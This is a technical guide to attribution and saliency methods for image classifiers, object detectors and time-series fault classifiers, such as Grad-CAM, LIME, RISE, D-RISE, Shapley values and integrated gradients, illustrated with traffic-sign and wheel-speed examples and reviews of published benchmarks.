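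$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial H^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k H^k\Big)$$

The saliency map $L$ is the weighted sum of the feature maps with negative values set to zero, so it does not show evidence against the class. The method needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass, which is the least computation of any method that produces a map that differs between classes.

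The drawback is low resolution. In VGG16, a standard network of the time, the last maps are 14 by 14 cells for a picture 224 pixels wide, so each cell is 16 pixels wide. The same reduction would turn a 64-pixel crop of a sign into a 4-by-4 grid. The software then enlarges and smooths the grid to match the picture, which makes the result look much more precise than it is.

Averaging the gradients can also make Grad-CAM highlight places the network did not use. Suppose the last layer has one cell for each of the regions A to D. One feature map responds to digits in A, and another responds to rims in B. The score depends on the digit map only at A, with a slope of 0.5, and on the rim map only at B, with a slope of 0.3. Averaged over four cells, the weights are 0.125 and 0.075, so A and B are highlighted in the right proportion. Now suppose some cloud edges in C also activate the digit map. The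 score doesn't depend on the digit map there, but Grad-CAM applies the same weight everywhere, so C lights up as brightly as A. A mechanism like this could explain reports of Grad-CAM highlighting things the network had never used, such as the one about road edges in a driving system.

### Methods that need only inputs and outputs

The simplest way to find out whether a region matters is to cover it and run the classifier again. Occlusion does this for each region in turn and records how far the score drops:

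$$o_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with region } i \text{ covered})$$

For the sign, this gives 0.5, 0.3, 0 and 0 after five runs. If nobody has divided the picture into regions, a grey square can slide across it instead. For a comparison in *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used a 64-pixel square that moved 8 pixels at a time over a picture 224 pixels wide. That makes 21 positions in each direction, or 441 runs.

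Occlusion fails when either of two regions is enough for the classifier's decision. If the classifier scores 0.9 whenever it has either the digits or the rim, covering one of them doesn't change the score, so both get an importance of zero and a reader of the map would conclude that neither matters. The patch itself can also affect the prediction. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval region on a plain canvas may lead a classifier to predict "balloon", and a grey square on a sign might resemble a sticker or another sign.

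LIME, from 2016, covers several regions at once and fits a simple formula to the results. It first cuts the picture into patches of similar colour, called superpixels. It then makes copies with random patches hidden, runs the classifier on each, and looks for the weights $w$ that best predict the scores from a list $z$ of which patches were visible:

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{z}\pi(z)\Big(f(z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2$$

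The factor $\pi(z)$ gives more influence to copies that resemble the original. The weight $w_i$ is the attribution for patch $i$. For the sign, LIME recovers $w_0 = 0.1$, $w_A = 0.5$ and $w_B = 0.3$ exactly, because the score is itself a weighted sum.

A network's score usually isn't a sum of separate contributions from each region. Suppose the score is 0.9 when both the digits and the rim are visible and 0.1 otherwise. With all 16 combinations of regions counted equally, the best fit gives the digits and the rim 0.4 each, with a starting value of −0.1. It therefore predicts 0.7 for the whole picture instead of 0.9. LIME draws a neat map even when the fit is poor, so the quality of the fit needs to appear next to the map. The superpixels are another weakness, because one that runs from the red rim into a red car behind it gets a single score for both. Petsiuk and colleagues blame the superpixels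 for LIME's inferior maps in their tests.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the regions are the players. Start with a blank picture, uncover the regions one at a time in some order, and credit each region with the rise in the score when it appears. The Shapley value is the average credit over all possible orders. If $v(S)$ is the score with only the regions in $S$ visible and $n$ is the number of regions, then

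$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\Big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\Big)$$

For the sign, uncovering A adds 0.5, uncovering B adds 0.3, and uncovering C or D adds nothing, regardless of the order. The values are therefore 0.5, 0.3, 0 and 0, which add up to 0.8.

Four regions have only 16 combinations, which a computer can test quickly, but fifty superpixels have about a quadrillion, so SHAP (2017) has to estimate the values. Working with single pixels takes even more computation. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that an image of 100 by 100 pixels needs 10,000 runs of the model for just one ordering of the pixels. They also suspected that partly covered images may differ so much from the training data that the scores mean little.

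More computing would not fix a subtler problem, which is that Shapley values can be identical for classifiers that respond differently when part of an image is missing. Suppose one classifier needs both the digits and the rim to reach 0.9, while another needs only one of them, and both score a blank picture at 0.1. Shapley gives the digits and the rim 0.4 each in both cases. Occlusion distinguishes the two classifiers, because covering the digits lowers the first one's score by 0.8 and leaves the second's unchanged. This difference matters greatly for safety, since a sticker over the digits would defeat the first classifier but not affect the second. Shapley values share credit fairly, but an engineer who wants to know what happens when part of a sign is missing should cover that part and measure the change in score.

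Two methods can also disagree without either being wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a network whose output is the smaller of two inputs, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller input at every step from the baseline, while the Shapley method splits the credit equally. They call the preference for one result "somewhat subjective".

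### RISE and the colour of the sky

RISE, short for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, uses random masks but no superpixels and no fitted formula. Petsiuk and colleagues draw a small grid, 7 cells by 7, and keep each cell with probability one half. They enlarge the grid to the size of the picture, which softens its edges, shift it by a random amount and multiply it with the picture. The classifier scores the result. After $N$ such masks $M_1, \dots, M_N$, the value of pixel $i$ is

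$$S_i = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M_i]}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_k)\,M_{k,i}$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Apart from the soft edges, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows, this is the classifier's average score over the masks that kept the pixel.

Consider the six masks that each keep two of the sign's four regions.

| Regions kept | A, B | A, C | A, D | B, C | B, D | C, D |
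|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Three of the masks keep A, and their average score is $(0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.70$. B gets $(0.9 + 0.4 + 0.4)/3 = 0.57$. C and D each get $(0.6 + 0.4 + 0.1)/3 = 0.37$. The sky and the pole contribute nothing to the score, but each gets more than half the value of the digits because masks that keep either one often also keep the digits or the rim, and because even a blank picture scores 0.1.

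How a reader interprets this heatmap depends on its colour scale. If the scale runs from blue at zero to red at 0.70, the sky and the pole appear green or yellow and look moderately important. If the software stretches the scale from the lowest value to the highest, as plotting tools often do, the sky and pole turn blue and B lands 60% of the way up, which happens to be the right proportion. But stretching also puts a bright red spot on a map whose values all lie between 0.499 and 0.502, where the differences are almost entirely due to chance. A colour therefore shows how a region ranks within one map, not how much it contributed, and reds in two pictures are comparable only if both use the same fixed scale.

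A simple correction is to take each region's average score over the masks that kept it and subtract its average over the masks that hid it. If every region is kept or hidden independently, as RISE does with its grid cells, the sky averages 0.5 either way and gets zero, while A gets $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$ and B gets $0.65 - 0.35 = 0.3$. With the six masks in the table, the correction would wrongly give the sky −0.27, because keeping the sky takes a place that A or B could have had.

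RISE takes a lot of computation. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, a deeper network. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of masks, so halving it takes four times as many. They acknowledge that some maps are noisy, especially when objects differ in size, and they show cases in which the method picked out the right features but could not get rid of the background. The masks' soft edges make the maps smooth, but a smooth map can still have blotches in the wrong places. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of methods for object detectors, nonetheless describes the maps as both smooth and noise-free.

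In the 2018 tests, RISE beat Grad-CAM, LIME and the sliding square on the deletion and insertion scores, which measure how quickly the class score falls or recovers as the pixels each method marks as important are removed or restored. The comparison was not quite even, because on ResNet50 RISE used 8,000 runs per image, LIME 1,000 and the sliding square 441.

Each run returns scores for every class, so the same masks can also produce a map for the runner-up class without extra runs. In one example from Petsiuk and colleagues, ResNet50 detected a cow among some sheep, and the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. An engineer whose classifier misread a 30 sign as 80 can compare the maps for both classes in the same way.

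### Improving one mask step by step

Thakur and Fischmeister (2020), in *A generalizable saliency map-based interpretation of model outcome*, tried to reduce the number of runs. RISE draws about 5,000 masks by their count, each without using the results from earlier ones, while their method revises a single mask about 1,000 times.

The method begins with a small random mask in which some cells are on and the others off. Each iteration enlarges the mask, applies it to the picture and reads the score $p$ for the class in question. It then keeps a random share $p$ of the cells that were on and switches on a random share $1-p$ of those that were off. A high score leaves most of the mask in place, and a low score replaces most of it. For the sign, a mask that shows only A and B has a score of 0.9 and will probably survive, while one that shows only the sky and the pole has a score of 0.1 and will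 probably be swapped for its opposite. Finally the method adjusts the values in the mask:

$$M \leftarrow \begin{cases} pM & \text{for cells that are on} \\ 0 & \text{for the rest} \end{cases} \qquad\text{then}\qquad M \leftarrow M + \eta\,\Delta V\,\Delta p$$

Here $V$ is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring cells, $\Delta$ is the change since the previous iteration, and $\eta$ sets the step size. The last term is meant to keep the mask from getting stuck.

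Reproducing this would require the original code, because the published rule has gaps. A newly activated cell has the value 0, and multiplying by $p$ keeps it at 0. Thakur and Fischmeister say that the last term penalises the mask heavily when the score barely changes, but that term is a product that includes $\Delta p$, so it is close to zero in that case. The rule also pushes the number of active cells towards half the total, whatever the size of the object. With 20 of 100 cells active and a score of 0.8, it keeps 16 and adds 16 of the other 80 at random. To single out a small sign, the method would therefore have to rely on the values in the mask rather than on which cells are active.

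The results are better than these gaps suggest, but weaker than Thakur and Fischmeister's claim that their method outperforms the others on both datasets and all three networks. In their reported results, it leads on insertion in five of six settings but on deletion in only one, mostly because guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that drops negative signals on the way back through the network, does better on deletion. Compared with RISE alone, their method scores better in five of six settings on each measure. On overlap with hand-drawn outlines of the objects, it beats RISE for two of the three networks and loses for VGG16.

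The revised mask reportedly settles in less than half the iterations RISE needs, in a test on pictures of one class, honey bees. But fewer iterations may not save much time. RISE's masks are independent, so a graphics processor can run many of them at once, while each revision of the other mask depends on the score from the previous step.

In the paper's most instructive example, two runs of an explanation method on the same image of broccoli highlighted regions that did not overlap. Thakur and Fischmeister do not name the method, and they present the case as a contradiction typical of methods that perturb the input. It may be a contradiction, but if the image contains several florets and any one of them is enough for the class, both maps could be right, just as either the digits or the rim was enough for the classifier with a spare. An engineer can find out by hiding everything except one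 highlighted region, and then everything except the other. Before putting a map from a perturbation method in a report, an engineer should at least repeat the run with a different random seed.

### From classifiers to detectors

Covering part of a street image may cause an object detector to move a bounding box, change its label or delete it. According to *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024), LIME and RISE can be adapted to detectors, but they mainly explain the class and cannot account for the box's position.

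D-RISE, which Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, introduced, keeps the random masks and changes what it measures. Each candidate box $j$ has a position $L_j$, a list of class probabilities $P_j$ and, in some detectors, an objectness score $O_j$, which estimates the chance that the box contains anything at all. D-RISE compares the box it has to explain, the target $t$, with every candidate in the masked picture:

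$$s(t, j) = \text{IoU}(L_t, L_j)\cdot\frac{P_t \cdot P_j}{\lVert P_t\rVert\,\lVert P_j\rVert}\cdot O_j$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Class similarity is 1 when the two sets of class probabilities have the same proportions and falls as they diverge. The highest match score among the candidates becomes the mask's weight, and the saliency map is the weighted sum of the masks. If the best-matching candidate for a stop sign has an IoU of 0.8, a class similarity of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.5, the mask's weight is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36.

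Because the three factors are multiplied together, the map does not show whether covering a region moved the box or changed the label. An engineer can find out by computing a separate map for each factor from the same runs. The background problem from the sign example remains, since the formula still raises the score of every pixel that happened to be visible in a high-scoring mask.

The target can also be a box that an investigator draws around a pedestrian the detector missed, to see which parts of the picture support it. Gradient methods cannot do this when there is no output to start from. In one of Petsiuk and colleagues' pictures, the detector missed a backpack, but the map highlighted its straps. They take this as a sign that the detector had learned the relevant features but lost the object in later processing. If a map highlights no relevant region, the model probably lacks the features.

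The D-RISE paper also tests the method on a detector with a known flaw. The detector was trained on pictures in which every fire hydrant and stop sign had a coloured dot at a corner of its box, and the dot was then moved elsewhere. When the dot made the detector report a hydrant where there was only background, D-RISE highlighted the dot. This is better evidence that D-RISE finds what drove a decision than a map that merely covers the right object, although a bright dot is easier to find than most real shortcuts.

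With 5,000 masks, explaining all the boxes in a picture took about 70 seconds for YOLOv3, a fast detector, and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN, which is slower because it first proposes regions and then classifies them. Both times are for a graphics processor of that period.

### Comparisons on driving pictures

Nogueira, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bounding Boxes in Deep Object Detectors Using Post Hoc Methods*, compared D-RISE with gradient methods on KITTI, a set of recordings from a car. To explain where the detector put a box, they used the length of the box's diagonal, because a gradient has to be computed from a single number. Street scenes made the task harder. KITTI images had about seven objects each, compared with fewer than three in the general-purpose set they also used, and the objects covered about a quarter of the area.

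They scored each map by the pointing game, which gives a map a point if its brightest pixel lies inside the object's box. Guided backpropagation scored 0.76, D-RISE 0.75 and Grad-CAM 0.44. The team still preferred D-RISE because it highlighted whole regions, while guided backpropagation produced scattered dots that were hard to interpret. Grad-CAM often picked up neighbouring objects. They recommend D-RISE when clarity matters more than speed.

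That advice is reasonable for someone who has to read the maps, but the pointing game measures localisation, and a high score is weak evidence of faithfulness. A program that always painted a red spot in the middle of the box would get a perfect score without running the detector.

In *Comprehensive Evaluation of End-to-End Driving Model Explanations for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues (2024) tried to measure faithfulness directly. They trained three models to predict from two video frames whether a car could accelerate, steer left or steer right, then covered the parts of the frames that each explanation ranked highest and measured how much the predictions changed. Covering whole objects, such as cars and lane markings, one at a time gave the best explanations for all three models. Integrated gradients came second for two models, and Grad-CAM narrowly came second for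 the third. The team acknowledges that the object-covering method had an advantage, because the test also works by covering parts of the image.

Tests on street scenes also show how much the ranking of explanation methods depends on the criteria. Mastroianni and Sager-Müller (2024), in *Validation of ML Models from the Field of XAI for Computer Vision*, explained networks that label every pixel of a street image. Grad-CAM took 4 seconds, the plain gradient 18, a version of occlusion 117 and LIME 144. For cars, LIME and occlusion placed 93% of their strongest pixels inside the object, Grad-CAM 47% and the plain gradient almost none. They still ranked Grad-CAM first, partly because its heatmap was the easiest to interpret. Ease of interpretation is a matter of plausibility, so the ranking is unsuitable for an assessor who needs faithfulness.

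These results come from particular networks between 2016 and 2024, so the rankings may not carry over to a current driving system. SHAP's mixed results in the 2026 trial by Priyadershi and colleagues are another reason for caution. Covering each suspected region separately takes little computation and checks any method's findings without relying on its formula.

| Situation | Method | Access needed | Runs per picture | Main risk |
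|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick search in a convolutional network | Grad-CAM | Internal layers | One forward, part of one back | Coarse, and may colour unused places |
| Fine detail is important | Integrated gradients | Gradients | 20 to 300 | Pixels that match the baseline get zero |
| There is already a suspect region | Occlusion | Inputs and outputs | One per region, plus the original | Misses a cue that has a spare |
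| Dozens of regions, limited computing | LIME | Inputs and outputs | About 1,000 | Poor fit, badly cut superpixels |
| A handful of regions must share the credit | Shapley values | Inputs and outputs | $2^n$ for $n$ regions | Same values for "both needed" and "either enough" |
| Closed classifier, no suspect yet | RISE | Inputs and outputs | 4,000 to 8,000 | Irrelevant regions get positive values |
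| Detector, including missed objects | D-RISE | Inputs and outputs | About 5,000 | Mixes errors of position and class |

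## Finding which moments and signals drove a time-series decision

A time series is also a block of numbers, so most image methods work on it with little change. For the wheel-speed recording with 200 rows and 5 columns, occlusion or integrated gradients returns a score for each of the 1,000 readings. But these scores can mislead in ways that are less common with photographs, and someone looking at the plot is less likely to notice.

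### What changes when the input is a signal

At 100 readings a second, a wheel's speed barely changes from one reading to the next, so replacing a single reading removes almost no information. Occlusion can then give every reading a score near zero. It failed in the same way on the sign classifier that needed only the digits or the rim, but a reading in a signal may have dozens of near-duplicates.

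The order of the readings also matters. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) describes a simple trading rule that recommends selling just after a price peak. A peak can only be recognised from three consecutive prices, not from any one alone, so a method that treats each price as a separate feature loses that context.

Sometimes the cue is a frequency. Suppose a wheel-speed sensor's toothed ring is slightly off-centre, so the reading rises and falls once per turn. At 60 km/h, a wheel with a 2-metre circumference turns about eight times a second, so a two-second recording contains about 17 ripples. If an engineer hides one ripple, the other 16 still reveal the fault, so a map over time may show nothing. Filtering out the frequencies around 8 Hz removes every ripple at once.

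A classifier's decision can also depend on the delay between two signals. A wheel that slows a tenth of a second after the brake pressure rises is probably responding to the brakes, while one that slows before the pressure rises is more suspicious. An attribution can highlight the rise in pressure and the drop in wheel speed, but it doesn't score the delay between them. An engineer who suspects that the delay matters can test this by shifting the pressure signal by ten readings and running the classifier again.

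Mistakes about which moments and signals drove a decision are hard to catch by eye, because a signal usually has no feature as recognisable as a rooster's comb in a picture. That example comes from *Explainable AI for Time Series Classification* (Theissler, Spinnato and colleagues, 2022).

In *XAI for time-series classification leveraging image highlight methods*, Makridis, Fatouros and colleagues (2023) drew each series as a line plot, trained an image classifier on the plots, and applied LIME and Grad-CAM. One of their datasets has 500 measurements of engine noise per case, used to diagnose a symptom in part of a car. The plots were less than 250 pixels wide, so at least two measurements shared each column, which can hide fast vibrations.

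The heatmaps also explained only one of the system's two networks, the one that took the plots as input. The other took the numbers directly. On the engine data, the plot network's precision was 0.70 and 0.75 for the two classes, compared with 0.86 and 0.84 for the full system. The team judged the heatmaps only by looking at them. Although the plots look familiar, a reader still needs to know what a suspicious stretch of engine noise looks like to interpret the heatmaps.

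### Choosing what to score

The engineer first has to choose whether to score single readings, stretches of time (usually called windows), whole signals or bands of frequencies. Single readings give the finest detail but are most affected by redundancy. Scoring whole signals is the right choice for deciding which sensor to inspect, but it doesn't show when the trouble began. Windows are a good default, but it matters where they start.

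Suppose a classifier reports "locked" if any wheel-speed reading is below 5 km/h, and it receives the readings 20, 20, 0, 0, 20, 20. If we split the series into two windows of three readings and replace one window at a time with readings of 20, a zero always remains in the other window. The class stays "locked" both times, so neither window looks important. If we instead use three windows of two readings, the middle window contains both zeros, and replacing it changes the class to "normal".

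Nobody knows in advance where the dip will fall, so it is safer to slide the window one row at a time and try several lengths. For 200 rows, each window length takes fewer than 200 runs, which is not much computing for most classifiers.

### Choosing the baseline

The result depends just as much on the replacement values. Here is what happens to the same six readings with different baselines.

| Baseline | Replace one low reading | Replace both low readings |
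|---|---|---|
| Zero | locked | locked |
| Mean of the series, 13.3 | locked | normal |
| Straight line between the neighbours | locked | normal |
| Readings from a normal recording | locked | normal |

Even replacing all six readings with the zero baseline leaves the class at "locked", because zero indicates the fault rather than missing information. The map is therefore blank, although the dip is the only reason for the decision. The other three baselines work only when the window covers both low readings.

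Replacing readings with the mean works partly by luck. If five of the six readings were zero, the mean would be 3.3, and replacing the whole series with it would still give "locked". A long fault distorts the mean of its own recording, so a mean taken from recordings known to be normal is better.

In another example, the classifier labels a series of six readings of 20 "normal". Replacing any one reading with a baseline of zero adds a fault and changes the class to "locked", so every reading looks decisive. If the baseline is the mean, which is 20, replacement changes nothing and every reading looks irrelevant. The label is "normal" because the series has no dip, which scores for individual readings express poorly.

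Developers often rescale each signal so that its average over the training data is 0. A zero baseline then stands for average wheel speed rather than a stationary wheel. Anyone reading a map should find out which kind of zero the software used.

Replacing a segment with a straight line between the neighbouring values avoids sudden jumps, but the classifier may respond to a perfectly straight stretch as it would to a frozen sensor. In *Class-Specific Explainability for Deep Time Series Classifiers*, Doddaiah, Parvatharaju and colleagues (2022) warn that drastic changes often produce series unlike the training data, for which the classifier's output is untrustworthy. Their method, DEMUX, takes its replacements from real recordings. It groups the recordings by similarity and, for each class, learns which ones to use from the group nearest to the series being explained and the group furthest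 from it.

### Time slices, frequency bands and statistics

Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues (2020), in *timeXplain*, turned these choices into a general tool. It uses SHAP to explain classifiers of a single signal. The software cuts the recording $x$ into slices, switches off random combinations of them, and estimates how much each slice contributes to the score. If $r$ is the replacement series, the altered series is

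$$z_t = \begin{cases} x_t & \text{if the slice containing } t \text{ is on} \\ r_t & \text{if it is off} \end{cases}$$

There are six choices for $r$: zeros, the average of a set of reference recordings at each moment, their overall average, random noise matched to the recordings at each moment, random noise matched to them overall, and a real recording. Averaging at each moment makes sense if every recording starts at the same event, such as the driver pressing the brake. If the recordings start at arbitrary moments, the fiftieth reading in one doesn't correspond to the fiftieth in another, so this average will be close to the overall one.

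With a real recording as the reference, the scores instead show what distinguishes the two series. They depend on which recording the software draws, so Mujkanovic and colleagues average over several draws, ten in their experiments, and draw from each class in turn. An engineer who wants to know why the classifier reported a sensor fault rather than a locked wheel could instead keep the scores from the locked-wheel recordings separate. This seems promising, although the paper leaves the meaning of these separate scores to future work. If the reference recordings differ so much that the scores keep changing, the team recommends going back to averages or noise.

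The same tool can switch off bands of frequencies, either by filtering a band out or by replacing it with the same band from a different recording. The bands are narrower at low frequencies, where the team expects most of the information. The tool can also change the mean or spread of the whole series without changing its shape, which could expose a classifier that reports a fault merely because the car was moving slowly.

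The number of slices is a compromise. With too few, a harmless stretch shares a slice with the fault and gets the same score. With too many, the software can try only a tiny fraction of the combinations, and the scores become noisy. The team's experiments used one slice per five readings, up to 30 slices, and 1,000 altered copies of each series. For the two-second wheel-speed signal, that rule gives 30 slices of six or seven readings, or about 0.07 seconds each.

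A map over time can mark a spike as important even if the classifier uses only frequencies, because cutting out the spike also changes the frequencies in the signal. The map therefore does not prove that the classifier works in terms of time. A comparison of explanations of eight classifiers on 33 datasets included RISE (unrelated to the image method of that name), which uses only frequencies. Its maps over time had a median correlation of 0.56 with those of a classifier that works on intervals of time, among the highest correlations in the comparison. It is worth computing maps over both time and frequency. If removing one narrow frequency band changes the score more than removing any stretch of time, the cue is probably a frequency.

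### Learning which readings to keep

The software can also search for a good combination of readings instead of trying random ones. Crabbé and van der Schaar's method, Dynamask, gives each reading a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1 and fades the reading towards the average of its neighbourhood as $m$ falls:

$$\tilde{x}_{t,i} = m_{t,i}\,x_{t,i} + (1 - m_{t,i})\,\mu_{t,i}, \qquad \mu_{t,i} = \frac{1}{2W+1}\sum_{s=t-W}^{t+W} x_{s,i}$$

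Here $t$ is the moment, $i$ is the signal, and $W$ is the number of neighbours on each side. The method can also use a gradual blur or an average of only past readings.

In the six-reading example with $W = 1$, each zero fades to $(20 + 0 + 0)/3 = 6.7$, just enough to change the class to "normal". If the dip lasted three readings, the middle one would have zeros on both sides, so its average would stay at zero and the class would still be "locked". The neighbourhood therefore has to be wider than the fault to erase it.

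To learn the mask, the software runs the classifier on the faded series and measures how far the prediction differs from the original. It then uses backpropagation to adjust the mask values. A second term in the objective pushes a chosen share of the values towards 1 and the rest towards 0. For 1,000 readings and a share of 5%, the target is 50 ones and 950 zeros. The user can raise the share step by step to see readings appear in order of importance.

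A mask of this kind shows which readings are enough to keep the prediction. In the example, one zero is enough for "locked", so the smallest mask marks either of the two low readings, but not both. Two runs may therefore mark different readings, as may have happened with the broccoli. Doddaiah and colleagues describe this variation as a well-known weakness of methods that learn perturbations. DEMUX stores good masks during a run to make its results more consistent. It also removes stretches that count equally towards several classes because, like fur on a cat or dog, they do not help tell those classes apart.

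Masks over time still miss the off-centre ring, because the ripple runs through the whole recording. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues, 2026) presents XACT, a method that converts the signal into a grid of time against frequency, masks cells of the grid, and converts the result back into a signal for the classifier. If the ripple occurred only in the second half of the recording, the mask could mark only 8 Hz in that half.

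The grid cannot be precise in both time and frequency. A standard Fourier grid built from half-second windows can separate frequencies about 2 Hz apart. With windows of a tenth of a second, it can only separate frequencies about 10 Hz apart, which is too coarse to isolate an 8 Hz ripple. XACT also works with wavelets, which give precise times for high frequencies and precise frequencies for low ones. On artificial data with a known answer, XACT highlighted fewer irrelevant features than the methods Frehr and colleagues compared it with. On two real datasets, no method was best by every measure.

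### Integrated gradients for signals

Integrated gradients usually starts from a series of zeros and scales every reading up together. Halfway along, the series 20, 20, 0, 0, 20, 20 is 10, 10, 0, 0, 10, 10, which has the same shape. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) argues that this never tests what happens when the relation between neighbouring moments breaks down. The scaled series may also be unlike any of the network's training data.

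Their method holds some stretches at their real values while it scales the others. If $M$ is 1 for the readings it scales and 0 for those it holds, the attribution for signal $d$ at moment $t$ is

$$A_{t,d} = \mathbb{E}_M\!\left[\,x_{t,d}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(\alpha\, M\odot x + (1-M)\odot x\big)}{\partial x_{t,d}}\,d\alpha \;\Big|\; M_{t,d}=1\right]$$

The method averages over random choices of stretches. To save time, the software draws a new mask at each step along a single path instead of repeating the whole path for each mask. In one test, the method took about 0.04 seconds per series.

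The scores no longer have to add up to the change in the output, so an engineer can't use that sum as a check. A more serious problem for wheel sensors is that the formula still multiplies by $x_{t,d}$. If the software feeds in raw speeds, a reading of exactly zero gets a score of zero, so the two readings that caused "locked" in the example would get no credit. Black digits have the same problem with a black baseline. Rescaling the signals only moves the problem to readings at the average, so explaining a dead sensor requires a baseline taken from normal driving.

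### The right moment but the wrong signal

An engineer investigating a sensor failure needs to know when it happened and which sensor failed. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) found that attribution methods are much better at identifying the moment than the signal. They tested ten methods on four kinds of network, using 70 mostly artificial datasets in which they had placed the informative readings themselves. A typical series had 50 signals measured at 50 moments.

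The methods often found the right moments, but within a moment they tended to give nearly every signal a high score, whether or not it mattered to the decision. If one wheel sensor failed, such a map would highlight all four wheels and the brake pressure, and a mechanic could replace the wrong part. The type of network affected the results more than the choice of method did, and many results were close to a random ranking. The networks classified more than 95% of cases correctly, so poor classification does not explain these results.

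Maps were better when the series had only one signal, or when a network built for images processed the whole table as a picture. Ismail and colleagues caution that they are not recommending the image approach, because it can make the classifier less accurate. They leave open why mixing time and signals causes the failure.

They do propose a correction that works with any attribution method $R$. It masks one moment at a time and measures how much the whole map changes:

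$$\Delta_t = \sum_{i,s}\big|R_{i,s}(X) - R_{i,s}(X \text{ without moment } t)\big|$$

For moments where $\Delta_t$ exceeds a threshold, the method repeats the calculation for one signal at a time to get $\Delta_i$. The corrected score for signal $i$ at moment $t$ is $\Delta_i \times \Delta_t$.

The correction improved the maps, but they were still far from reliable. They were scored on a combination of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. For one type of network, the correction raised the plain gradient's score from 0.331 to 0.399 on data where the informative block stayed in the middle, and from 0.225 to 0.335 on data where the block moved.

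It also takes far more computing. For 200 moments and 5 signals, the first step needs 200 extra maps. If 20 moments pass the threshold, the second step needs another 100.

Anyone who implements it will also have to decide how long to mask each signal. The text describes masking a signal at the moment in question, but the notation in the published algorithm masks it for the whole recording. Masking the whole recording would give each signal the same $\Delta_i$ at every moment, so the map could not show that brake pressure mattered early and wheel speed late.

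Another check for the wheel sensors needs less computation. Once a map has highlighted a moment, the engineer can replace each of the five signals in turn over a short window around it and see which replacement lowers the fault score. This takes five runs per window. If no single replacement changes the score, two signals may be carrying the same information, and the engineer can then replace the signals in pairs.

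### What later comparisons found

Jang and colleagues compared TIMING with 13 other methods, but not with Ismail and colleagues' correction. They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to methods whose scores can be positive or negative. For example, if removing one reading lowers the fault score by 0.3 and removing the next raises it by 0.3, removing both together appears to do nothing, even though both matter. Their measure instead removes readings one by one and adds up the sizes of the changes, which gives 0.6 in this example.

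On hospital records used to predict deaths, plain integrated gradients scored 0.342 by this measure, TIMING 0.366 and Dynamask 0.052. Two newer mask methods, Extrmask and ContraLSP, scored 0.204 and 0.013. The ranking reversed when the team removed the top 20% of readings together and counted how many predictions stayed the same. A lower figure means that the method found more important readings, and Extrmask and ContraLSP did best, at about 93% and 92%, compared with 97% for integrated gradients.

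TIMING's gain over integrated gradients also varied a lot. When readings were replaced with zeros, its score was 110% higher on data from a boiler but only 1% higher on data from freezers. On the hospital data, TIMING scored 0.597 against 0.549 with zeros, but only 0.250 against 0.243 with averages, where another gradient method matched it. A test that replaces readings with zeros may favour methods that use zero as their baseline.

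The comparison mainly used one simple type of network, and Ismail and colleagues had found that the type of network matters most. The results still suggest that plain integrated gradients is a reasonable place to start and that newer methods are not necessarily better. These findings don't establish which method to trust for a particular car, so it is safer to check the stretch of time and the signal that a map highlights by replacing them.

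### Fault diagnosis in recorded test drives

Before production, manufacturers test control units on a rig that connects real hardware to a simulated car. Each test drive produces long recordings that engineers have to analyze to diagnose faults. In *An explainable hybrid deep learning-enabled intelligent fault detection and diagnosis approach*, Abboush, Ghannoum and Rausch (2026) trained networks to do this and used attributions to see which signals the networks relied on.

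Their rig simulated a petrol car. A person could drive it with a steering wheel and pedals in the city, on the highway and through lane changes, while software injected faults into signals on the CAN bus. One network identified the type of fault, which could be noise, a wrong scale, a constant offset, or two of these together. Another identified whether the fault was in the sensor for the accelerator pedal, the steering angle, the engine speed, or two of these. Both networks also had a class for healthy recordings.

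The inputs were 24 signals, such as engine power, throttle position and the air-fuel ratio. In each network, convolutional layers first detected short patterns, and a recurrent network then followed them over time by carrying information from one moment to the next. The fault-location network was right in 97.40% of cases and the fault-type network in 97.19%, compared with 74.45% and 85.66% for the best simpler network.

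The team explained the decisions with integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, and two methods that approximate SHAP, Gradient SHAP and DeepLIFT SHAP. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity for an input with its activity for a baseline input. The team ran each method with four baselines: zero, the mean, the median and random values. On the fault-location network, DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP each took under 4 seconds, integrated gradients took about 20 seconds, and DeepLIFT SHAP took about 33 seconds.

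The team averaged the scores over the dataset and ranked the signals by their importance for locating faults. Engine power came first, followed by the flow through a pressure control valve and the air-fuel ratio. The scores again depended on the baseline. A zero baseline tended to exaggerate importance, and random values made the scores vary widely, especially for engine power.

Next they retrained the fault-location network on the top ten signals.

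| | 24 signals | 10 signals |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.40% | 95.62% |
| Training time | 22,999 seconds | 5,413 seconds |
| Test time | 5.01 seconds | 4.54 seconds |

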